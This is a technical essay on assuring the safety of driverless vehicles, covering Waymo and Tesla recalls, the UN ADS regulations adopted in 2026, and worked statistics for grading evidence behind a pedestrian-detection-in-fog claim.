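A company that operates its own fleet can introduce this remedy quickly, without understanding exactly why the software failed. The evidence is also easier to check than the inside of a neural network. An assessor can compare records of where the vehicles drove with records of rain and flooding, and count how often a vehicle was on a restricted road while the restriction applied.

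But a restriction depends on the information that triggers it. Rain upstream can flood a road where it is dry, and water can remain for hours after the rain stops. Suppose the fleet would encounter 100 impassable floods in a year, 90 of them on roads and at times that the restriction covers. If Waymo applied it perfectly, the vehicles would avoid those 90, but in the other ten cases they would still depend on software that may slow the vehicle but still let it enter the water. An assessor would therefore want to know how many past floods fell outside the restricted roads and times, and how the vehicles behave when they encounter water there.

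The restriction also reduces the service, perhaps when people most want a taxi. The company therefore has a reason to make the restriction as narrow as possible and to lift it soon. Lifting it restores the original claim, so the developer needs evidence that the new software stops in front of deep water. Tests on closed roads could vary the speed limit, the water depth and the traffic behind the vehicle.

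Tesla has taken almost the opposite approach with FSD. In a post included in NHTSA's July letter, the company wrote that the system "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Without a weather limit, safety in bad weather depends entirely on the monitor and the driver. Enforcing a limit would still require a way to recognise bad weather, but forecasts and reports from other cars can warn of a fog bank before the car reaches it.

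### Freeway construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo reported another recall, this time because of a changed road layout. Its vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive in them at speed. The recall covers 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which can occur together. The vehicle may fail to recognise the zone, or it may wrongly prioritise other hazards. For example, it might recognise the cones but still move into the closed lane to keep its distance from a lorry. The first resembles the failure in the Tesla crashes and the second resembles the failure in the flood, so a single recall can involve both kinds.

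A good map is also not enough in a construction zone, because it can become wrong within a day when workers move the cones. The painted lane lines, normally a reliable guide to where a car may drive, can then lead into the closed area.

### Whether better causal features would have helped

In the Tesla crashes, the system apparently did not recognise that its view was too poor. In San Antonio, the Waymo vehicle responded to the hazard but chose the wrong action. Better causal features might have helped in the Tesla crashes but would probably have helped much less in San Antonio. This is an inference, as NHTSA and Waymo have not published an analysis of this question.

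When FSD failed to detect a vehicle in glare or dust, the vehicle's outline may still have been faintly visible in the camera image. A detector that relied on outlines and was trained on low-contrast images might have found it. But if glare had turned that part of the image completely white, no detector could have found the vehicle there. Tesla could investigate which happened by running a second detector, trained on images with poor visibility, on the stored images from the nine crashes.

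Causal features could be more useful for the monitor than for the detector. A monitor trained mainly on fog might associate fog with a grey sky and wet roads, and then miss a dust cloud on a sunny day. The relevant factor is how far the cameras can see, which a monitor could estimate directly. If the dashes between two lanes start 12 metres apart and the camera can make out only five of them ahead, visibility is about 60 metres, whether the cause is fog or dust. The system could then slow down before it missed any vehicles. The monitor would need other cues on roads that are unmarked or covered in snow.

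For the flood, the causal features are the water's depth and current, because they determine whether a vehicle can get through. The shiny surface only shows that there is water. A model could estimate the depth from how much of a kerb, a signpost or another car remains visible, and this might have given the San Antonio vehicle stronger evidence of the danger. But muddy water hides the road, so the depth in the middle may remain unknown however good the model is.

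The vehicle could also have acted safely without a better estimate. It had already identified the lane as potentially impassable, and a rule to stop at such a lane until someone had confirmed that it was safe would have kept it out of the water. The argument from causal features concludes only that a model's estimates stay accurate in new conditions, so all five of its premises could be true and the vehicle could still drive into the flood. A safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how the vehicle responds to each hazard, with tests of that response when perception works correctly.

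## What the UN regulation of June 2026 lets an assessor demand

Both US cases arose after the vehicles were on the road, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on ADSs, to suit both systems. They let an assessor question almost any part of a developer's evidence about fog, snow or a new city, but provide few numbers to judge it by.

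### Two agreements and two dates

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Once an authority in one country approves a vehicle type, the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the US, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes a GTR as a non-binding template that each country may choose to implement.

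Regulation 185 and GTR 26 share their technical basis but differ in who reviews the safety case. A type-approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, while any assessor the country designates can review it under GTR 26. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals, as its delegate pointed out in January, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents.

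The Administrative Committee of the 1958 agreement and the Executive Committee of the 1998 agreement held the votes. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the US as supporters.

The formal notice of Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News also expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, which is wrong for Regulation 185. The notice still calls the regulation a draft, although the committee has voted for it.

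GTR 26 has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes a GTR. Each country should then begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the US will almost certainly not turn the text into US regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. China told the forum's working party that its national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

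### The management system

Suppose the developer whose pedestrian images all date from April to September applies for approval under Regulation 185. The authority first looks at the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last vehicle leaves service. According to Sidley, the January draft of the GTR requires periodic independent audits of this system, internal and external.

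Such an audit examines the organisation rather than the vehicle. An auditor could ask who decides whether a replacement camera needs new detection tests, or who should have noticed that the images stop in September. Good answers make it more likely that the company will discover a failure in the detector before a pedestrian is hurt, but they don't show that the detector works in winter.

A separate draft guidance document sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Delegations and outside organisations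 have submitted many proposals for changing the rules or the guidance. An assessor can cite these proposals as arguments, but they are not binding.

Two proposals from July 2026 show how much the guidance could matter. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes one that would stop expecting a company to actively develop its staff's competence through structured training, and refer instead to the existence and maintenance of training plans. Under that wording, an auditor could confirm that a plan exists without finding out whether anyone had learned from it. The other proposal would delete "effective" from a reference to "effective communication channels", with the stated aim of streamlining the text.

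### Describing the operational design domain

The manufacturer also has to describe the ODD. According to Sidley, the January draft requires this description to cover geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users and traffic. The assessor can therefore ask directly about winter. If the ODD includes snow, the safety case needs evidence collected in snow, and if it does not, the developer has to explain how the vehicle will avoid driving in it.

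Conditions that each fall within a listed limit can still be dangerous in combination. Heavy rain and a speed of 48 km/h may each be acceptable, but at that speed a wet road nearly doubles the stopping distance in Vassilev and colleagues' formula. A detector that recognises a stop sign in time on a dry road may therefore recognise it too late on a wet one.

The draft guidance therefore refers to links and dependencies between ODD parameters. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed in April 2026 to change "parameters" to "attributes and their respective values", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). In the rain example, the attribute-level dependency is that the permitted speed depends on rain. An assessor can test only the value-level dependency, which is that the vehicle may drive at 50 km/h in light rain but must drive at some lower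 speed in heavy rain.

There is no common vocabulary for these values yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics that the original texts did not address. Two manufacturers may therefore describe the same fog as "light" and "moderate". An assessor can avoid this problem by asking for visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, which she can also compare with the conditions in the test recordings.

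### Simulation and other test environments

The instruments provide for evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Amendments submitted two weeks before the vote added a GTR paragraph on simulation toolchains, the linked programs that generate the scene, the sensor data and the vehicle's response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

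This is one of the more useful provisions for weather. A developer whose simulator left radar unchanged in fog, as FogDrive does, would have to declare that the simulator cannot test radar in fog. CARLA sets fog as a percentage, so a developer who used it would have to work out the visibility at each setting before she could state the scope in terms that match the ODD. If she had compared simulated and real fog only at visibilities from 50 to 200 metres, results at 30 metres would fall outside the scope, and she would need other evidence for that visibility.

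The scope should also state what kind of conclusion the simulation can support. For example, a simulation that ranks two networks correctly may still understate how many pedestrians each network misses. A developer could truthfully call such a toolchain validated and still use it for a claim it can't support.

According to Sidley, the authority judges whether the test environments are suitable, and it may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. An assessor who doubts a fog simulation can therefore ask the developer to repeat some of the runs in real fog, and doesn't have to prove the simulation wrong first.

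### Sensor failure and blocked sensors

Under the June amendments, the manufacturer must also describe how each ADS feature responds to failures, for instance by switching to a fallback, relying on redundant or different systems, or withdrawing some automated functions. A broken cable to the front camera clearly counts as such a failure.

It applies less clearly when fog blinds a working camera, because nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of case. A developer could describe the response to a broken camera in detail and leave out the blinded one, so the assessor should ask where the safety case covers it.

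She should also ask for tests of any claim that one sensor can replace another. Unlike a diagram showing a camera, a lidar and a radar, a test with the camera lens covered would reveal whether blocking the camera makes detection worse, as it did for Park and colleagues.

The fallback itself can be dangerous. Under the regulations, a vehicle that cannot continue should reach a "mitigated risk condition". Canada's examples of where it might stop include the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot. In fog, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Cases in which the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision were discussed when the guidance was drafted, but were left for the next phase of work. Until then, the developer has to justify its choice of stopping place in the safety case without much guidance.

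### The safety case and the careful driver

The January draft states the basic driving requirements in general terms. Sidley quotes one rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and another that the system must detect and respond to whatever matters for its driving. Neither sentence makes an exception for fog or glare. If the developer includes fog in the ODD, the assessor can ask how the vehicle will detect a pedestrian in fog.

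The safety case has to show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech, the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A July 2026 proposal for the guidance describes this driver as a general concept and would ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it.

The comparison is useful in bad weather because careful drivers slow down. In the earlier example of 60-metre visibility, a driver with a two-second reaction time had to drive no faster than 18 m/s (65 km/h). An ADS that reacts in the same time but drives at 25 m/s is driving less carefully, and the assessor can say so without needing the regulation to set a numerical limit.

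However, the result depends on how the manufacturer applies the concept. Suppose 1% of the driving takes place in fog, where human drivers have the same crash rate as elsewhere. If the ADS crashes five times as often as they do in fog but 20% less often in all other conditions, its overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 5, or about 84% of the human rate. The ADS would pass a comparison of average crash rates even though it is far worse than human drivers in fog. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate comparison in each difficult part of the ODD.

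The regulation may not always specify how an assessor should check a requirement. In September 2026, the United Kingdom reported that Regulation 185 contains some requirements without specific assessment provisions and some assessment provisions without a corresponding requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. A manufacturer has to meet a requirement whether or not it has an assessment provision, but two authorities may check it in different ways.

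### New places and new vehicles

WMG also proposed extending the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows" in the draft safety case guidance to cover traffic density and types of dynamic elements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The phrase plausibly describes when an existing safety argument still holds after a change in where the vehicle operates.

On that reading, WMG's additions are sensible. Electric scooters, for example, would be a new type of dynamic element. Denser traffic would produce combinations of speeds and distances that the old tests did not cover, which is what premise 5 in the causal argument is about.

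But a list of behaviours is not enough to establish premise 4, that people respond to the same cues in the same way. Pedestrians who look at an oncoming car might usually wait in one city and usually walk in another. The model's predictions can then fail in the second city even though it has no new behaviour, road user or traffic density. The assessor would need data on how often each cue leads to each behaviour in both cities.

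Companies such as Wayve license driving software to several carmakers, and authorities would repeat much of the work if they reviewed it separately for each vehicle. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested considering whether authorities could approve an ADS as a separate technical unit, as they already do for some vehicle parts. Their paper lists difficulties, including that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

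The proposal includes validation in vehicles, which is necessary because a detector such as StreamPETR can lose most of its accuracy when the cameras move. An authority could reasonably accept the same audit of the software company for both vehicles, but not the same detection results.

### What a confirmatory test can confirm

The authority can also carry out or require confirmatory tests. The June amendments clarify that the GTR's detailed track-test provisions apply "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required", which suggests an assessor doesn't have to use a track in every case.

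A small number of tests can refute a claim but cannot establish a very low failure rate. Suppose the developer claims that the system misses 0.2% of pedestrians at 40 metres in fog. The assessor runs 20 independent tests with a pedestrian dummy, and the system detects it each time. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is still about 14%. Lowering that limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 tests without a miss.

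If the true miss rate were 15%, though, the same 20 tests would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss. At a rate of 0.2%, that chance would be only about 4%, so a single miss would give the assessor good reason to demand more evidence.

The assessor will learn most by choosing conditions that the developer did not use for training or tuning. In the invented city, she could test with a dummy in a dark winter coat at dusk. If the developer knew the exact test months in advance, the developer could train the system on similar scenes, and the result would be weak evidence of how it handles other unfamiliar conditions.

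### Monitoring after deployment

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authority. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on this monitoring, the management system and the safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Monitoring can catch changes that nobody foresaw, but only after people have been exposed to them.

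A gradual loss of performance is harder to recognise than a crash. Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians in summer and 0.5% in December, and no one has been hit. Whether the manufacturer has to report this depends on what counts as an unreasonable risk.

Two proposals would narrow the draft guidance on that point. SAE International proposed that a loss of performance should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the declared ODD (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The other, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would include changes "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation" but delete a reference to reduced safety margins. The proposals would spare authorities many trivial reports, but they would also make it easier for a manufacturer to regard the December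 figure as normal variation.

An assessor can limit this problem before deployment by asking the manufacturer to state how much variation it expects. If the safety case gives an upper limit of 0.3% for missed pedestrians in any month, a rate of 0.5% clearly exceeds it.

The manufacturer also needs a way to find the misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could give early warning, based on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to other vehicles separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. The time remaining before a collision scored 0.832.

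The recordings come from human drivers, so these scores may not apply to an ADS. A more basic problem arises if the vehicle calculates distances from its own detections. It then has no distance for a pedestrian it fails to detect, and the indicator stays normal as the vehicle passes close to her. Finding such cases requires an independent source, such as a second detector or people who review a sample of the stored images.

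The June amendments require the vehicle to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, which should help investigators after a crash. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 210 metres in the first 7 seconds, so the images should show whether fog or glare was already visible when the system still had time to respond. Investigators could also use them to check whether another detector would have found a pedestrian involved in the crash.

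### Causal features and numerical thresholds

Sidley and Inside Global Tech do not mention causal features in their accounts of the drafts, and neither do GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the two instruments. They also describe no duty to explain how a model reaches its outputs. Summaries can omit provisions, so a developer would need to check the wording of both instruments to confirm that they contain no such duty.

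Later discussions suggest that any such duty is limited. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper raising concerns that end-to-end systems offer limited visibility into their decisions and make the cause of an accident difficult to find. Japan proposed identifying the main issues, discussing possible requirements specific to these systems and then considering amendments. This would be less necessary if the regulation already required manufacturers to explain how such models reach their decisions. The next working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be performance-based and technology-neutral under its terms of reference. A rule that every model must use causal features would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

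An assessor can still ask for causal evidence when the developer relies on it. If the developer claims in the safety case that the pedestrian detector ignores road brightness, the developer has to support that claim like any other. The assessor could ask for results on images in which only the brightness changes. If the developer makes no causal claim, the assessor can ask for another reason why summer test results should hold in winter. The developer might respond with winter tests, and causal features would then be unnecessary.

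The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate the company's procedures for data, model development, testing and changes. One intended advantage is that authorities would not have to approve each model update again. But Jost and colleagues found that retraining can change which road users a model relies on, so a good procedure would have to require the company to record each retraining and repeat the tests afterward.

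Sidley states that the draft GTR sets no objective and quantitative performance requirements. It therefore sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians in fog and no limit on how much performance may fall in a new city. The instruments do contain some numbers, such as the 7-second recording period. A proposal of May 2026 also included a deceleration of 4 m/s² for one type of fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but that figure doesn't specify how well the vehicle must detect obstacles. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 113 metres to stop, nearly twice the visible distance in 60-metre fog.

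### The EU and British rules

The EU already regulates fully automated vehicles through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Like Regulation 185, it provides for type approval. The UN instruments have a wider scope because they also cover systems that drive by themselves, for example on a motorway, but may ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 into its approval framework.

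Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a comparison similar to the UN's, with "careful and competent" human drivers, and requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles for assessing vehicles. Developers most need to know how specific these principles are about weather and data, because the human comparison alone leaves open, as the UN's does, whether to use average or separate results.

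### How much depends on the assessor

The case for rules without fixed tests is strongest for changed conditions, because no authority could write a test for every combination of fog, road, clothing and sensor. If it chose ten, developers would have a reason to optimise their systems for those ten, and good results would be weaker evidence of how the systems perform in the others. A fixed test, such as a required detection distance for lidar, might also favour one technology, since it would not apply to a system that uses only cameras. A safety case lets the assessor ask about the weak points of the particular vehicle.

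The objection is that the assessor has to find those weak points herself. The developer knows which images are missing from the training data and which settings it tried before choosing the final model. An assessor who doesn't know that these questions matter may accept an average score over a large test set. The US system largely avoids this dependence on the assessor's knowledge, because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Compliance with such standards is easier to check, but they are harder to write for conditions nobody has measured yet.

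Mutual recognition makes the assessor's skill more important, because one authority's approval can allow sales in many countries. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on authorities' competencies also applied to authorities that receive approvals, and the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to those that grant them. This division of labour makes sense, but the receiving country then relies on the questions the first authority asked. Manufacturers could also have a reason to apply where they expect the easiest review.

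The objection supports adding a few minimum demands that every authority makes, such as separate results for each type of weather in the ODD and a list of the conditions missing from the training data. It does not mean that the UN should replace the safety case with a list of fixed tests. The forum has created a workshop to help countries apply the rules uniformly, and the workshop first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the forum's working party has also set up a task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios. If one authority discovered that several systems missed pedestrians in winter coats at dusk, this exchange could lead the others to ask every applicant to test for it.

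## Grading the evidence for one claim: pedestrian detection in fog

Suppose a developer has fitted a new lidar to its driverless taxis and wants to run them in a city with foggy winters. The safety case includes this claim:

In fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres, at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians.

The developer is invented, and all the figures for its vehicles and tests are illustrative. An assessor can test the claim only if the developer defines its terms. Here, an encounter is a case where a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path or about to enter it, and nothing hides her from the sensors at 30 metres. A miss is an encounter in which the system has not reported her by the time the vehicle is 30 metres away. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a damp road needs 26 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s²,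 so 30 metres leaves a small margin.

The developer also has to explain why 1 in 10,000 is good enough. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give a template for connecting a perception system's errors to a vehicle's crash rate. It multiplies how often a dangerous situation occurs, how often perception fails in that situation, and how often such a failure ends in a crash. Suppose the vehicle has one encounter per mile, 1% of its miles are in fog, and one miss in ten ends in a collision. The rate is then

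0.01 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 = 1 collision per 10 million miles

If the developer cannot support the figure of one in ten, it can assume under the template that every miss ends in a crash, which gives one collision per million miles. The assessor has to judge this rate together with the rates for other hazards, because the safety case limits the total risk from all of them.

### What four standards add

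ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, also requires developers to test known triggering conditions and look for unknown ones. A triggering condition makes a system behave dangerously although nothing in it has broken. It has to be more specific than "fog" to be testable, for example "a child in a dark coat at 30 metres, with 100 metres of visibility and a wet road". Burton and colleagues noted in 2019 that the preliminary edition concentrated on driver assistance, but the 2022 edition also covers driverless systems.

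ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a link between the claim and the data by having the developer derive requirements for the model and its data sets from the vehicle's safety requirements. One such requirement might be a minimum number of recordings with the new lidar in each band of visibility. If the vehicles later encounter a kind of fog that the recordings lack, the developer has to reconsider the requirements.

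UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers the safety case as a whole and provides for independent assessment. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass marks. It also adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements used after deployment to check whether a claim still holds. For the fog claim, for example, reviewers could identify pedestrians in stored sensor data and measure the share that the vehicle had not reported at 30 metres.

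The University of York's 2021 guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers a single learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. It divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, with an argument for each. Test data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Recordings from the old lidar would be less relevant, and a set without children would be incomplete. The developer also has to keep the final test data away from the people who train the model.

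None of the four sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians in fog or a number of encounters to test. The developer has to work out the number of encounters from the maximum miss rate.

### How many encounters the claim needs

If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

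(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per mile, that is 30,000 miles in fog. If fog covers 1% of miles, the vehicles must drive three million miles in ordinary traffic to collect them. Fifty test vehicles each driving 200 miles a day would take 300 days.

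A test of 30,000 encounters is enough only if the vehicle misses no pedestrians. After one miss, the developer needs about 47,000 encounters in total, and after two, about 63,000. Even a vehicle with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 encounters. The developer should therefore plan for a longer test or build a detector that is much better than the claim requires.

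Salay and colleagues use a different formula for the upper limit:

upper limit = m + z · √( m(1 − m) / N )

Here m is the observed miss rate, N the number of test samples and z a constant that depends on the confidence level. They recommend this approximation when N exceeds 30. But if the developer observes no misses, m and the upper limit are both zero, so 40 successful tests would seem to prove the detector perfect. When misses are very rare, the assessor should require the 3/n calculation or an exact equivalent.

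The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the 30,000 encounters come from 300 foggy nights, and the lidar fails all night if condensation forms on its window and otherwise works. The developer then has only 300 independent observations, and the upper limit is 1%. For most causes of failure, the encounters are partly dependent, so the assessor needs the number of days, places and vehicles as well as the number of encounters.

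Independence matters even more if the developer tries to derive the miss rate from single lidar scans. Suppose the detector overlooks a pedestrian in 10% of scans, and an encounter counts as a miss only if it overlooks the pedestrian in four scans in a row. If the errors are independent, the miss rate per encounter is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues explain that errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from one moment to the next, because the drops and flakes move, but errors caused by an object's reflectance are not, because the object reflects just as poorly in the next scan. If the errors all come from the 10% of pedestrians whose coats absorb the laser light, the detector overlooks them in all four scans, and the miss rate per encounter is 10%.

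### A new mix of conditions

The developer will also want to know how often the vehicle misses pedestrians overall, in all weather. Salay and colleagues split this rate by condition:

overall miss rate = Σ (miss rate in the condition × share of encounters in the condition)

Suppose another vehicle misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in clear air and 1 in 1,000 in fog. If 1% of its encounters are in fog, its overall rate is

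0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199

If the company moves it to a city where 10% of encounters are in fog, the rate becomes

0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.000109

The second rate is about 5.5 times the first, although the detector performs as well as before in both conditions. The vehicle misses ten times as many pedestrians in fog as the claim allows, even though the first rate, about 1 in 50,000, is well below 1 in 10,000.

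Reweighting means changing the shares in this formula. As in the earlier day-and-night example, the developer needs no new tests if the miss rate within each condition stays the same. The shares must refer to encounters, not hours or miles. If fog mostly forms in the early morning, when children walk to school, it could cover 1% of miles but 3% of encounters. The overall rate in the first city would then be about 0.00004, twice the figure above. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of weather conditions from meteorological services, but warn that it varies by place and can depend on the driving situation. Their example is poor visibility from rain or snow, which is more likely when the road is slippery.

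Reweighting fails when the miss rate within a condition changes. Suppose the new city has denser fog, in which the vehicle misses 1 pedestrian in 100. With 10% of encounters in fog, the true overall miss rate is about 0.001. The reweighted estimate is still 0.000109, which is too low by a factor of nine. No choice of weights can correct this, because the old data contain no encounters in dense fog. A new lidar causes the same problem in all weather, because the old miss rates were measured with the old lidar.

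The developer can sometimes turn the second problem into the first by dividing conditions more finely. If it has tested separately at visibilities of 50 to 100 metres and 100 to 200 metres, moving to a city with denser fog changes only how often each band occurs. But each band needs its own tests. If one band has 3,000 encounters and no misses, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and this uncertainty matters more in a city where that band is common.

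### The SAE method for grading claims and evidence

The arithmetic shows how much evidence the claim needs, but the assessor also has to judge the quality of that evidence. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the graphical notation commonly used for safety cases gives limited guidance on this. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) writes that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases "remain underdeveloped" compared with the effort put into constructing them.

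Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose a method, which they published through SAE International. They grade the support for each claim in two domains:

- Procedural support: has the developer specified a process for establishing the claim?
- Implementation support: can the developer show that its staff applied the process?

For the fog claim, a written rule that staff must measure visibility with an instrument before every test is procedural support. The instrument's records from the test days are implementation support. A developer can have either without the other, since staff may ignore the rule, or an engineer may measure visibility when no rule requires it.

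The method grades the status of each piece of evidence separately from how well it supports the claim. This is sensible because a finished and approved report on clear-weather tests could get a high grade for status but give almost no support to a claim about fog.

The paper provides detailed scoring tables and covers who should carry out assessments and when. Schnelle and colleagues, who wrote it at Waymo, intend the results mainly to help a company decide what to improve. They describe the method as a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole safety case, "not conclusive on its own". An outside assessor can use the same questions but has less reason to accept grades that a company gives itself.

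### Four items of evidence

The table shows grades for four invented items of evidence in each of the two domains. The grades are simplified and do not use the paper's scales. "Status" here means whether the item is complete and applies to the current vehicle.

| Item | Result | Procedural support | Implementation support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog tests | No misses in 2,000 passes | Strong | Partial | Complete |
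| Simulation | 20 misses in 1,000,000 encounters | Strong | Partial | Complete |
| Causal-feature test | No detections lost in 5,000 altered scans | Strong | Strong | Out of date |
| Fleet data | 4 known misses in 200,000 fog encounters | Weak | Partial | Complete, but from the old lidar |

In the tests in real fog, the developer drove towards pedestrian dummies on 20 days, with 100 passes a day. The procedure was good, but the visibility records for four of the days are missing, so the assessor can be sure of the fog density in only 1,600 passes. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 3/1,600, or about 1 in 530, which is nearly 20 times higher than the claim allows. These tests are the most direct evidence in the safety case, but the usable passes come from only 16 days, and the dummies may reflect laser light better than real coats do.

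The simulation gives a much lower figure. With 20 misses in a million encounters, the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 34,000, well within the claim. The implementation grade is only partial because the developer has compared the simulator with real fog at 60 metres but not at 30 metres. At 60 metres, the detector missed 2% of simulated dummies and 6% of real ones (60 out of 1,000). If the simulator understates misses by the same factor of three at 30 metres, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 11,500, which still satisfies the claim. But with only 1,000 real passes, the factor could be as high as 3.7, which would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 9,200 and no longer satisfy the claim. The factor could also be quite different at 30 metres.

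For the causal-feature test, the developer took 5,000 scans in which the detector had found a pedestrian and altered everything except the laser points from the pedestrian's body. It replaced the wall behind the pedestrian with a hedge, removed reflections from the wet road and added false points like those from fog. The detector still found the pedestrian every time. But the developer has since retrained the detector, and retraining can change which features a model uses. Even if the test were up to date, it would only show that such alterations cause a lost detection less than once in about 1,700 scans. The claim allows only one miss in 10,000 encounters, so a rare dependence on the background could still cause more misses than that.

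The fleet data come from 20 million miles with the old lidar. Four known misses in 200,000 fog encounters give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 22,000, but only if there were no others. The developer had no procedure for finding pedestrians whom the vehicle had passed without detecting, so it learned of a miss only when a passenger or pedestrian complained. If people reported one miss in ten, there were about 40, and the miss rate was about 1 in 5,000. The data also don't show how well the new lidar detects pedestrians. They are much better evidence of how many encounters happen in fog and how pedestrians behave there, provided the records show how dense the fog was.

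An assessor should not average these grades or add the items together. The simulation and the real tests may share a weakness, for instance if the developer modelled the simulated pedestrians on the dummies used in the real tests. Suppose each of the four items has a 1 in 10 chance of being misleading. The chance that all four are misleading is 1 in 10,000 if their weaknesses are unrelated, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all leave out people in absorbent clothing.

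On these figures, the developer has not established the claim. It could collect more encounters, exclude fog from the ODD for the first winter, or limit the speed in fog to 30 km/h, at which the vehicle needs about 11 metres to stop. At that speed, the system could report pedestrians later, when they are closer and easier to detect, but the developer would need new tests at the shorter distance.

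### When a causal-feature test could justify fewer encounters

The causal-feature test could be more valuable if it let the developer use encounters in clear air, where 99% of miles are driven, as evidence about fog. Suppose detection depends only on the number and arrangement of laser points that return from a pedestrian. A pedestrian at 80 metres in clear air may return as few points as one at 30 metres in fog. The detector should then be equally likely to find either.

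The assessor could accept this substitution if four conditions hold:

- The developer has run the causal-feature test on the current detector with the new lidar, and altered all the surroundings that plausibly matter.
- Measurements in real fog show how many points pedestrians return there and in what arrangement.
- The clear-air encounters cover the same numbers and arrangements of points.
- For equal points, the detector misses as many pedestrians in fog as in clear air.

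The developer can check the fourth condition with relatively few passes by testing where misses are common. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians who return only five points in clear air. With 400 passes in fog at which the dummy also returns five points, the developer can measure the miss rate in fog to within about 3 percentage points. If that rate were 20%, the argument would fail.

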